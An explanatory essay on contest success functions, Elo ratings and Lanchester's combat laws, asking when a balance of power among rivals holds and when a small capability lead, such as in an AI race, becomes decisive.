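# Contest functions and increasing returns to capability: when a balance of power holds and when a small edge becomes decisive

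## The question and the basic ideas

A balance of power exists among a group of actors when none of them can overpower the rest. Scholars developed the idea for states, but it also applies to firms, armed factions and rival research teams. In each case, the question is whether the balance holds when one actor gains an advantage. Suppose 100 actors each have 100 units of something useful in a fight, and one of them improves by 10%, to 110 units.

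When one of 100 equal actors gains a 10% lead, its share of the total rises only from 1% to 1.1%, and the other 99 together still have 90 times as much. The effect of that lead depends on the kind of contest. A sprinter who runs 10% faster than everyone else wins every race. A wheat farmer with a 10% larger harvest earns about 10% more but gains no power over the other farmers. For an army, the result depends on whether it fights the others one at a time or all at once, and on what it gains from each victory. To predict the outcome, one has to know what the units are, how they turn into victories, who can join with whom, and whether next year the lead will be 20% or 5%.

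### Capability and its units

Capability means whatever an actor brings to a contest, such as troops, money, computing power or skill. A contest is any situation in which several actors commit capability to get something they cannot all have, such as a province, a market or control of a computer network. Saying that one actor is "ten per cent better" is meaningful only if we specify which capability we are comparing.

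Which side of a conflict looks stronger can depend on the unit used to measure strength, as the Spanish conquest of the Americas shows. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of a chapter from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence. One commenter cited Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a small group with better technology can take an empire, since each had defeated millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had also carried diseases to which they were immune, seized the opposing leaders, and recruited far more than a few hundred local rebels. The conquerors were far behind if only Spanish soldiers are counted, but they may not have been behind at all if everything that decided the war is included.

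How much a unit counts can also change. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagined a company going from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% because the resource it holds suddenly becomes the one that matters. He thought this not too likely, but the possibility is a reason to ask how long a given unit will remain the right one to use.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

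Returns are what each further unit of capability adds to the result. Under diminishing returns, each unit adds less than the one before, just as a second lock on a door usually adds less safety than the first. Under increasing returns, which economists also call convex returns, each unit adds more than the one before. For example, the last tenth of a bridge is worth more than the other nine tenths combined. The table gives invented results, in points, for an actor with one to four units.

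| Units of capability | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 22 | 40 | 160 |

The fourth unit adds 2 points under diminishing returns, 10 under constant returns and 70 under increasing returns.

If the 100 actors follow the pattern in the last column, a leader with 10% more capability than each rival gets a result 21% larger than each of theirs, but this is still only about 1.2% of the total for all 100. Increasing returns alone don't mean that the leader takes everything, though people often assume they do. Returns would have to be much steeper for a 10% edge to amount to control, and how steep they are in a given kind of contest has to be measured.

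### What "balance of power" means

Political scientists use "balance of power" in two senses, and Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, blames much of the confusion in the field on mixing them. In the first sense, balancing is something states do, either by building up their own forces, which Defense Priorities calls internal balancing in *Grand strategy*, or by forming alliances, which is external balancing. In the second sense, a balance is an outcome, whatever the states intended.

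A balance of power can form even when most states do not balance. Suppose state B is growing dangerous, and state A arms against it while C, D and E do nothing. If A's effort is large enough, the outcome is still a balance. Fiammenghi's historical example is Napoleonic France. Many states sided with France, and in 1809 Austria fought it almost alone, but the resistance of a few first-rank powers was enough to put French security at risk repeatedly.

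A *balanced distribution* is a spread of capability in which no actor can overpower the rest. A *stable balance* is a balanced distribution that returns towards balance after one actor gains a small lead. A pencil standing on its point is balanced but not stable, because a slight push topples it. *Hegemony* is a state in which one actor holds all or nearly all the power.

Fiammenghi's own contribution is a curve that relates a state's relative power to its chance of survival. At first, more power makes the state safer because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Past a certain threshold, its allies begin to leave, neutral states take sides against it, and further gains make it less safe. If it still keeps gaining power, it reaches a second threshold, where no coalition can stop it. Other states then side with it (political scientists call this bandwagoning) because opposition is pointless,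 and its safety rises again. An actor with 110 units among 99 others with 100 each is presumably far from that second threshold. How far depends on how capability turns into winning, which Fiammenghi takes as given.

### Winning now and a lead that grows

The curve also leaves out time, as Fiammenghi points out. It shows how safe a state is at each level of power, but not whether the state will get from one level to the next. Whether the leader can beat the others today is therefore a separate question from whether its lead will grow.

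People arguing about power often confuse whether power is balanced now with whether that balance is stable, but one does not imply the other. Suppose a leader starts 10% stronger than each of 99 equal rivals, and its capability grows by 20% a year while theirs grows by 10%. After seven years it is twice as strong as any single rival, and after 52 years it is stronger than all 99 combined. Power was balanced at first, because the leader could not have overpowered the group, but the balance was not stable. If the lead instead halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, then even a leader strong enough to win today has only a short time to do so.

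The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Commenters in a discussion that KatjaGrace opened disagreed about what the United States could have achieved with it. One thought that the United States might have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The Soviet test does not settle this disagreement, because a temporary lead could still have been decisive while it lasted.

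Increasing returns can occur in how capability turns into victories, or in how victories and reinvestment turn into further capability. A chess player slightly stronger than the field may win most of the tournaments, even though winning doesn't make her play any better. A gap can also widen without any contest, as when money in an account with a slightly higher interest rate grows steadily faster than the same amount in other accounts.

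Leads usually shrink because of *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from those who have it first to others, by sale, copying, leaks or independent discovery. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expects techniques close to civilian uses to reach the world's militaries fast, and techniques from purely military research to be harder to copy, which gives the first mover a longer advantage. A military can also have a device without having the capability it makes possible. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a mobile airfield.

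A *decisive strategic advantage* is at the far end of the scale. Bostrom uses the term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. It differs from hegemony because an actor may have such an advantage and never use it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, requiring the leader to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Under both definitions, whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world may also require much more than the power to destroy it.

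The stakes change a good deal if the lead falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that the winner of a technology race then cannot dominate the other nations, at least not all of them together, and that they may catch up in time. The first point concerns whether a lead allows domination, and the second whether the lead lasts.

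### Two intuitions about spreading capability

Many people feel that if capability is widespread, its holders will restrain one another, because an aggressor faces many others of about its own strength and any would-be ruler gives the rest a reason to unite. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, calls this the "logic of balancing" and traces it to two mechanisms in earlier scholarship. Kenneth Waltz held that the wish to survive pushes states towards balance, and that a disrupted balance will return in one way or another. Robert Gilpin emphasized that an expanding state faces rising costs and shrinking gains, partly because its power weakens with distance from home. Both mechanisms are forms of negative feedback, in which a lead sets off forces that reduce it. The claim is therefore about whether the balance is stable, as well as who could beat whom today. Vitalik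 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar hope in arguing for the diffusion of AI.

The opposite intuition starts from steep returns, where a slightly better actor wins much more often. In that case, improving everyone equally does not protect the others from the leader. Suppose the leader has 110 units of capability and each of the others has 100. If everyone's capability grows tenfold, the leader has 1,100 units against 1,000. The gap has grown from 10 units to 100, and the ratio is unchanged. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that applies this reasoning to AI, and quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that in a rapid enough burst of progress a lead of "mere months could be decisive". With positive feedback, where a gain brings further gains, even an edge that is too small to be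 decisive at the start can become decisive later.

Rival states have not always kept one another in check. Hui compared Europe between 1495 and 1815 with China between 656 and 221 BC. Both systems had frequent wars, sovereign territories and shifting balances of power, but Europe stayed divided while China came under a single ruler. In Hui's account, states that sought domination could divide and deceive their opponents, and could reform their own taxation, armies and administration so that conquest helped fund more conquest. On this view, a well-run state can counter the rising costs of expansion.

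Even in the European record, whether states combine against a leader depends a lot on what the leader wants. Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) examined five centuries and found that coalitions against a would-be hegemon were frequent within Europe but much less so against the leading sea power. In the global maritime system, greater concentration of power went with fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory. If they are right, the 99 may fail to combine because the leader does not frighten them enough. Daniel Nexon's review of four books on the subject, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concluded that the stronger versions of the theory do not fit the evidence, though a weak version might.

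This does not show that the other side is right. People who argue from steep returns often move from "can beat any one of the others" to "can beat all of them", which is far harder. In the 2014 discussion, for example, one commenter argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget could dominate the world without outproducing it, by aiming at a narrow target such as the main armies or by stealing what others make. Christiano replied that a thousandfold rise in productivity would still leave such a team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. Theft helps only an actor who is better at it than everyone else, and Christiano thought a rich firm more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize other people's.

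*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) similarly argues that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power, and that in the conquests people cite as counterexamples, only one side had made the breakthrough. This seems right, but it leaves open what counts as a small lead, which depends on the contest.

### The order of work

To judge a particular case, it helps to consider the leader's chances against a single rival first, then growth, and then the leader's chances against a coalition. The coalition comes last because we can't predict what it would achieve without knowing how its members' capability adds up.

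1. Choose the function. A contest success function is a formula that turns the contestants' capabilities or efforts into chances of winning or shares of a prize, and different formulas give the leader with 110 units very different prospects.
2. Check whether an actor can concentrate its strength, so that many of its units act on the same target at once. Where it can, numbers count for more.
3. Estimate decisiveness, which is how strongly a small edge raises the chance of winning. Use evidence from contests of the same kind.
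4. Allow for responses. The weaker side may work harder, give up, or shift its effort to something the leader has neglected.
5. Separate attack from defence, and count the places that a defender has to protect. A 10% edge in one does not imply a 10% edge in the other.
6. Examine the markets in which the actors earn their resources, since some pay the best performer out of all proportion to its lead.
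7. Test the dynamics: work out whether this year's lead produces a larger or a smaller one next year, with diffusion included.
8. Add coalitions. Ask whether the other 99 would combine, how much of their capability they could bring to bear together, and whether some of them would do better by joining the leader.

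## Choosing a function that turns capability into a chance of winning

Luck plays some part in most contests, so a leader with 110 units of capability against a rival's 100 is not certain to win. A contest success function converts the two capabilities into a probability of winning. Economists mostly use one of two forms, which *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares. The ratio form depends only on the ratio of the capabilities, so 110 against 100 gives the leader the same chance as 1,100 against 1,000. In the difference form only the gap matters, and the leader's chance is the same at 110 against 100 as at 1,010 against 1,000. The choice of form can affect the leader's chance of winning more than the size of the lead does.

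### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock used the ratio form to study lobbying, in which firms spend money competing for a favour from the government. For two contestants the formula is

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here p₁ is the first contestant's chance of winning, C₁ and C₂ are the two contestants' capabilities in the same unit, and m is decisiveness. The second contestant's chance is 1 − p₁. Odds are often easier to think in, because the odds on the first contestant are (C₁/C₂)^m. With 110 units against 100 and m = 5, the odds are 1.1⁵, or about 1.61 to 1, which is a 62% chance.

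With any number of contestants, each one's chance is its own C^m divided by the sum of everybody's:

pᵢ = Cᵢ^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m + … + Cₙ^m)

The table gives the leader's chance of winning at several values of m, first against one rival and then in a free-for-all against 99. Each rival has 100 units.

| m | 110 units, one rival | 110 units, 99 rivals | 200 units, 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.1% | 2% |
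| 2 | 55% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 5 | 62% | 1.6% | 24% |
| 10 | 72% | 2.6% | 91% |
| 20 | 87% | 6.4% | over 99.9% |

At m = 20, the leader with 110 units beats any single rival seven times in eight but wins the free-for-all only about once in 16. It would need an m of about 48 to have an even chance of winning the free-for-all, while an actor with twice the capability of each rival would need an m of only about 6.6. These figures treat the 99 rivals as separate entrants, each seeking the prize for itself, so they don't apply to a coalition.

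Whether returns increase depends on m and on how far the contestant has got. If m is 1 or less, returns diminish throughout. If m is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Hirshleifer gives the turning point for two contestants as

C₁/C₂ = ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m)

and the chance of winning there is (m − 1)/2m. For m = 3 and a rival with 100 units, the turn comes at 79 units, where the chance is one in three. For any m it comes before parity. A leader facing one rival is therefore always past the range of increasing returns, however decisive the contest.

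Increasing returns last longer when a contestant has many rivals, because it needs far more capability to reach the turning point, where its chance of winning is still (m − 1)/2m. With m = 5 and 99 rivals of 100 units each, returns increase until the leader has about 231 units and a 40% chance of winning. An actor with 110 units, or even 200, would still gain more from its next unit than from its previous one.

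### The difference form

Hirshleifer's alternative for two contestants is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The symbol k is decisiveness again, but this time per unit of capability. If one side's strength is in soldiers and k is 0.04, then k becomes 40 when the same strength is in thousands of soldiers. The ratio form's m stays the same whatever the size of the unit. With many contestants, the formula becomes

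pᵢ = exp(kCᵢ) / (exp(kC₁) + exp(kC₂) + … + exp(kCₙ))

Returns increase up to parity and diminish after it. At parity, an extra unit of capability adds k/4 to the chance of winning, which is one percentage point when k is 0.04.

With k = 0.04, the difference form gives a contestant with 110 units about a 60% chance of beating one with 100. The ratio form with m = 4 gives 59%, so results at this scale could not distinguish the two forms. If both sides' capability grows tenfold, to 1,100 and 1,000, the ratio form still gives 59%, but the difference form gives 98%. If each side instead receives 1,000 extra units, the difference form stays at 60% and the ratio form falls to 51%. The claim that improving everyone equally does not protect the weaker side is therefore true under both forms if "equally" means by the same percentage, and under the difference form the weaker side ends up much worse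 off. If "equally" means by the same amount, the weaker side's chance of winning rises under the ratio form.

Under the ratio form, a contestant with no capability is certain to lose if its rival has any capability. Under the difference form, it still has a chance of beating a rival with 100 units, which is 1.8% when k is 0.04 and 12% when k is 0.02.

### Which form suits which contest

For military contests, Hirshleifer chooses between the ratio and difference forms according to the conditions of the fight. He expects the ratio form to apply on an undifferentiated battlefield, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits fights in which the loser has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted, so a beaten side need not lose everything. He adds that even a country that surrenders may keep something,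 because the victor finds it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. He thought the same distinction applied to lawsuits, political campaigns and lobbying.

His second reason for preferring the difference form in war was that an army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, so returns should increase right up to parity. He compared this with Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which put the turning point slightly away from equal numbers. Dupuy attributed this to German units being more effective.

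This second reason is weaker than the first. In the ratio form the turning point comes before parity, but only just before when m is high. Against an opponent with 100 units, it is at 92 when m is 5 and at 99.5 when m is 20. Battle records would have to be very precise to tell 99.5 from 100.

The difference form also faces a well-known objection, which Hirshleifer discussed in later work. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, quote his example that, under this form, 1,000 soldiers have the same advantage over 999 as three have over two. Any reasonable allowance for luck would give the side with 999 soldiers a better chance than the side with two. The ratio form therefore looks like the safer default for comparing contests of very different sizes, while the difference form is easier to defend when all the contests are about the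 same size.

### The assumptions behind the two forms

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked in the other direction. He began with general properties that a contest might have, called axioms, and derived the formulas that satisfy them. The first five are common to both forms:

1. Every contestant's chance is between zero and one, and the chances add up to one.
2. More capability raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others'.
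3. Names don't matter. If two contestants swap capabilities, they swap chances.
4. In a smaller contest among some of the contestants, their chances keep the same proportions as in the full contest.
5. The result of the smaller contest does not depend on the capabilities of those left out of it.

Together these axioms imply that each contestant has a score that depends only on its own capability, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all scores. How capability becomes a score depends on one further axiom. If multiplying everyone's capability by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, the score must be C^m, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to everyone's capability leaves the chances unchanged, the score must be exp(kC), which gives the difference form. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a wider family that satisfies a mixture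 of the two requirements and includes both forms as special cases.

The last axiom gives a practical test. Both armies could double in size, or both could gain a thousand soldiers. Someone who knows the contest can often say which change would leave the odds the same, even with no idea of m or k.

Yu (2025) points out in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that the proofs based on these axioms work only for three or more contestants, and that there are counterexamples with two. The fifth axiom also fails if a third party ties down some of one fighter's forces. For example, a country at war with one neighbour may have to leave half its army on the border with another, and then the size of the second neighbour's army affects the war.

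Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object to the fourth axiom. It implies that a team with no chance of winning a tournament also has no chance of beating any team that could win it, which is plainly false in sport. They replace it with an axiom about pairs of contestants and derive a different formula based on differences. With two contestants, the chance of winning rises linearly with the gap between their scores until victory is certain, whereas in Hirshleifer's difference form the chance approaches certainty without reaching it.

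The third axiom fails in many contests because a side's chance of winning depends on who it is as well as on its capability. A defender behind walls may beat an attacker of equal strength, and a judge may favour one party. The usual fix is to multiply one side's score by a constant. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* interpret this constant as a relative measure of fighting skill or some other advantage. If the constant is 2, that side wins two times in three when capabilities are equal.

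Yu's own extension adds a head start, a fixed score that a contestant has before making any effort. Suppose m = 1 and three contestants with efforts of 2, 1 and 0 each have a head start of 1. Their scores are 3, 2 and 1, so the first contestant wins half the time. If everyone's effort doubles, the scores become 5, 3 and 1, and the first contestant's chance of winning rises to 56%. With head starts, equal percentage growth in effort can therefore favour the leader even when the rest of the formula is the ratio form. A head start also removes the awkward result that a contestant who makes no effort must lose.

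### Where the luck comes from

A contest success function can also be derived from assumptions about luck. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, suppose that each side's performance depends on its capability and on random noise, and that the better performance wins. The function's formula then depends on how the noise is distributed and how it combines with capability.

If noise adds to capability and follows a bell curve, the result is the probit model. Each side's chance of winning also depends only on the gap in capability, but no simple formula gives it, which is probably why few people use the probit for conflict. If the noise instead follows the extreme value distribution, which is slightly lopsided, the result is exactly the difference form. Daniel McFadden derived this in 1974 while studying how people choose among options.

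The ratio form arises when noise multiplies each side's capability and follows the inverse exponential distribution. Hao Jia proved that with more than two contestants, no other distribution produces this form. So one can ask whether luck removes a fixed amount or a fixed percentage of each side's capability. A storm that sinks ten ships of any fleet it meets is closer to a fixed amount, while a disease that kills a tenth of any army is closer to a fixed percentage, which suits the ratio form.

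The same derivation shows that m measures how small the swings of luck are. As m approaches zero, luck outweighs capability and the sides' chances become equal, and as m grows without limit, the strongest side always wins. A typical swing (one standard deviation, on a percentage scale) multiplies or divides performance by about 3.6 when m is 1, by 1.3 when m is 5, and by 1.07 when m is 20. A 10% lead is much smaller than the first two swings but larger than the third. This also explains why the sprinter who runs 10% faster than everyone else almost always wins. If runners' speeds vary by about 1% from race to race, m is roughly 130, and she would lose to a given rival about once in 200,000 races, leaving aside falls and false starts.

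The case m = 1 can arise from a research competition. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If one firm runs 110 experiments and the other runs 100, each of the 210 is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first firm has a 110 in 210 chance of winning, or 52%. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, proved a more general equivalence between ratio-form contests and contests that rank competitors by noisy output.

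Here, m would be higher if the number of experiments grew faster than the capability being measured. Suppose capability is measured in money, and a firm with twice the budget can run four times as many experiments because it can afford to automate them. The contest then has m = 2 with respect to money, though the luck in each experiment is unchanged.

### A family that contains both

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, illustrates the choice between the difference and ratio forms with an example. Suppose two fighters face one and have some chance of winning. If the enemy grew to 1,000, the larger side would need 1,001 fighters to keep the same chance under the difference form, and 2,000 under the ratio form. Neither answer is obviously right, and there is no reason the true number should be one of these rather than something in between.

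Hwang's solution is a family of functions with one more parameter, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

p₁ = exp(κC₁^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)) / [exp(κC₁^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)) + exp(κC₂^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ))]

At ρ = 0 this is the difference form, and κ (kappa) is the same as k. As ρ approaches 1, it becomes the ratio form, and κ becomes m.

Hwang calls ρ the elasticity of augmentation. When side 2 adds one unit, side 1 must add (C₁/C₂)^ρ units to keep its chance of winning the same. If side 1 is twice as large as side 2, it must match each new enemy soldier with one of its own at ρ = 0, 1.4 at ρ = 0.5, and two at ρ = 1. In the example of the fighters, the answer is about 1,026 at ρ = 0.5.

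In *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, Hwang (2012) identifies the constancy of this elasticity as the basic property that the ratio and difference forms share, and estimates its value from battle records. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a form in advance. With enough contests of different sizes to compare, they can use the data to see which of the two forms a given kind of contest is closer to.

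### Returns depend on the unit

The two forms are more closely related than they appear. Since C^m is the same number as exp(m × ln C), where ln is the natural logarithm, the ratio form is equal to

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(m(ln C₂ − ln C₁)))

This is the difference form, with the logarithm of capability in place of capability and m in place of k. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is the same distance, so 100, 200, 400 and 800 are evenly spaced. Whether a contest has the ratio form or the difference form therefore depends on the scale used for capability. Hwang makes a similar point at the end of his chapter on the subject. He argues that since nobody knows the correct unit of fighting effort, choosing a function amounts to choosing how to transform whatever one can observe.

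The same goes for increasing returns. Take a ratio-form contest with m = 1 against an enemy of 800 soldiers.

| Own soldiers | Chance of winning | Points gained from the last doubling | Points gained per 100 extra soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1% | – | – |
| 200 | 20.0% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 800 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 4.2 |

In the same war, each soldier added to an army raises its chance of winning by less than the one before, but each doubling of the army raises that chance by more than the last until the two sides are equal. "Increasing returns to capability" therefore means nothing until the unit of capability is specified, because anyone free to choose the unit can get either answer.

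Some units are better than others, though. Soldiers and money have a natural scale because we can add them. Two armies of 400 make an army of 800, at least on paper, and a government can ask what the next million will buy. Skill, intelligence and quality have no such scale, because they don't add up in the same way; two mediocre chess players, for example, don't have the combined skill of a grandmaster.

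### Chess ratings as a contest success function

Chess has a very well-known contest success function, though players rarely call it that. The Elo system gives every player a rating and predicts results from the gap between two ratings. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the game's international federation, gives a close approximation to the official tables:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

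where D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and P is the player's expected score. A 100-point lead gives 64%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. This is the difference form, with k equal to about 0.0058 per rating point.

On this scale, "10% better" has no fixed meaning. Ratings of 1,100 and 2,750 are each 10% higher than ratings of 1,000 and 2,500, but the player rated 1,100 should score 64% against the one rated 1,000, while the player rated 2,750 should score 81% against the one rated 2,500. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would change no prediction, but the first pair would then be rated 100 and zero. The FIDE rating regulations (2023) describe the scale as arbitrary.

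One could just as well replace each player's rating with 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400, so that 1,600 becomes 10,000 and 2,000 becomes 100,000. The predictions for every game would stay the same, but the formula would become the ratio form with m = 1. Returns to skill increase until a player catches up with the opponent when skill is measured in rating points, but diminish from the start when it is measured in the new units.

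A rating is calculated from results, so it doesn't show what a player had to put in to get it. Jia and Skaperdas similarly separate inputs from capability in war, where labour and weapons first produce military capacity, and the capacities of the two sides then produce a victory. Suppose each doubling of a player's training budget added 100 rating points. Chess would then be a ratio-form contest in money with m of about 0.83, so returns to money would diminish throughout. If each doubling added 400 points, m would be about 3.3. Finding the actual number of points per doubling requires evidence about training, because the Elo formula doesn't provide it.

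Even within chess, the curve is only approximate. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared predictions with actual games and found that favourites scored less than predicted for mid-sized rating gaps. In 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, favourites scored 88.2%, while the formula above predicts 91%.

An expected score is also not quite a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A player who scores 64% over 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72. Both records give the same score, but the second has less than half as many wins.

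### Errors to look for

The most common error is to leave out the unit of capability. One cannot apply a value of m estimated for soldiers to budgets without knowing how many soldiers a given budget buys.

Another is to trust a formula chosen because it was easy to work with. Jia and colleagues think the ratio form is probably popular because multiplying all the efforts by the same number leaves the chances of winning unchanged, which is mathematically convenient. They report that economists use the difference form less because in several standard models it yields no equilibrium in fixed choices. These are good reasons for a theorist to prefer a formula, but they aren't evidence about wars or markets. A simple precaution is to do the calculation both ways. In the example above, the two forms gave almost the same result for 110 units against 100, but for 1,100 against 1,000 the ratio form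 made the stronger side a modest favourite and the difference form made it a near-certain winner.

Hirshleifer's p can be either a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. The same formula applies whether two firms split a market 52 to 48 according to their advertising or one of them has a 52% chance of an exclusive contract. To allow for contests that end in a draw, Jia and colleagues describe a version with a constant added to the denominator, as if nature were a third contestant. With 110 units against 100, m = 1 and a constant of 100, the leader wins 35% of the time, the rival wins 32% of the time, and neither wins in the remaining 32% of cases.

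The mistake matters most when there are many rivals. An actor with 200 units against 99 rivals with 100 each gets 24% at m = 5. If that is a share of the prize, the actor gets 32 times as much as any one rival, but the rivals together still hold about three quarters. If it is the probability of winning the whole prize, there is a 24% chance that all 99 rivals get nothing.

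## Checking whether strength can be concentrated: Lanchester's laws

A contest success function treats each side's capability as a single number. But in a battle, 2,000 soldiers who arrive in ten groups of 200 may achieve much less than 2,000 who arrive together, if the enemy can turn all its weapons on each group before the next arrives. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for two kinds of fighting, one in which a force can concentrate its fire and one in which it can't. M. Osipov developed similar models in Russia at about the same time, as Slavík and Švígler note in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026).

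### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose x fighters face y fighters, and everyone can aim at any enemy. Each fighter on the first side disables enemies at a rate of a per hour, and each fighter on the second side does so at a rate of b per hour. When a target falls, whoever was shooting at it picks another. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting:

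dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

Here dx/dt means the rate at which x changes. To see who wins, it helps to find something that stays the same throughout the battle. The quantity a·x² changes at the rate 2a·x·(dx/dt), which is −2ab·x·y. The quantity b·y² changes at the rate 2b·y·(dy/dt), which is also −2ab·x·y. Both fall equally fast, so

a·x² − b·y² = constant

This is the square law, under which a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each fighter times the square of the number of fighters. The difference in strength between the two sides stays constant throughout the fight, so only the weaker side can reach zero, as MacKay explains in *Lanchester combat models* (2005). If the first side wins, it has √(x₀² − (b/a)·y₀²) fighters left, where x₀ and y₀ are the starting numbers. For example, 110 fighters beat 100 equally good ones and have 46 left.

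### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

Numbers count for less when fighters can't combine against one target. On a narrow bridge, each soldier in front fights one opponent while the rest wait. If d duels are going on, the two sides lose b·d and a·d fighters per hour. Something similar happens when artillery fires blindly into a wood. Each shell hits more people if more are hiding there, so losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

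dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

In both situations the two sides' losses are always in the ratio b to a, whatever their numbers, so

a·x − b·y = constant

This is the linear law, under which fighting strength is effectiveness times number. Under this law, 110 fighters who beat 100 equals have only 10 left. When the fighters are equally good, the two laws always predict the same winner of a single battle, but they predict different losses for the winner, which matters a great deal if the winner has to fight again.

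One side may be able to aim while the other can't. Slavík and Švígler analyse a model, first published by Seymour Deitchman in 1962, in which guerrillas aim at a regular army that can only fire into the area where they are hiding. Suppose ten guerrillas face 100 soldiers, and each soldier hits any particular guerrilla at a thousandth of the rate at which each guerrilla hits soldiers. The guerrillas win and five survive. The army would need about 142 soldiers to beat them.

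### Defeating a divided force

If a united force of 1,000 fights 2,000 equally good fighters in one battle under the square law, the 2,000 win and have 1,732 left. In a second case, the 2,000 are split into ten groups of 200, and the united force fights them one group at a time, without rest or replacements.

| Groups defeated | United force left, square law | United force left, linear law |
|---|---|---|
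| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 980 | 800 |
| 2 | 959 | 600 |
| 5 | 894 | 0 |
| 9 | 800 | – |
| 10 | 775 | – |

Under the square law, the united force wins every battle and finishes with about 775 fighters. It loses only 20 fighters to the first group, because 200 people don't last long under fire from 1,000. If each fighter disables one enemy a day, the first battle takes about five hours, and on average only about 100 of the group are still shooting during it.

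Under the linear law, the united force loses 200 in destroying each group. It has no one left after the fifth battle, while 1,000 of the enemy remain, as many as would have survived one big battle.

The same calculation works for any number of equal groups. If the enemy's Y fighters are split into N equal groups, each group reduces the square of the united force's numbers by (Y/N)². All N groups together reduce it by Y²/N, so the united force wins if it starts with more than Y/√N fighters. The table shows how many it needs against a total of 2,000 enemy fighters.

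| Number of groups | Needed under the square law | Needed under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 632 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 2,000 |

MacKay gives an example of unequal fighters, with numbers that roughly match the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. One side has twice as many units, but the other side's units are three times as effective. If the larger side stays together, it wins. If the smaller side can split the larger side in half and fight the halves one at a time, it wins with 58% of its units left.

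Osipov considered a law between the linear and square laws, with an exponent of 1.5. With that exponent, a united force would need 928 fighters to defeat the ten groups, so 1,000 would still be enough. The next step, estimating decisiveness, addresses which exponent best fits real battles.

Even under the square law, the leader with 110 units would beat the first of its 99 rivals, who have 100 each, with 46 units left and then lose to the second. To defeat all 99 in turn, it would need about 995 units, or ten times as many as any one of them. It would need 9,900 to defeat them all together, or under the linear law. If the leader could replace its losses after every battle, however, 110 units would be enough to defeat all 99 in turn.

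The rivals must also stay apart. If the five groups that remain after the fifth battle in the earlier example join up, they have 1,000 fighters against 894 and win with 447 left. If they join up only after a sixth defeat, they would lose, because their remaining 800 fighters would face 872. Whether they would join up in time depends on how coalitions form.

Dividing the enemy doesn't help if one's own force has to divide too. MacKay points out that two identical battles fought side by side end just as one large battle would, so ten simultaneous battles of 100 against 200 are no better for the smaller side than one of 1,000 against 2,000. The smaller side does better if all 1,000 can fight the enemy's groups of 200 one after another.

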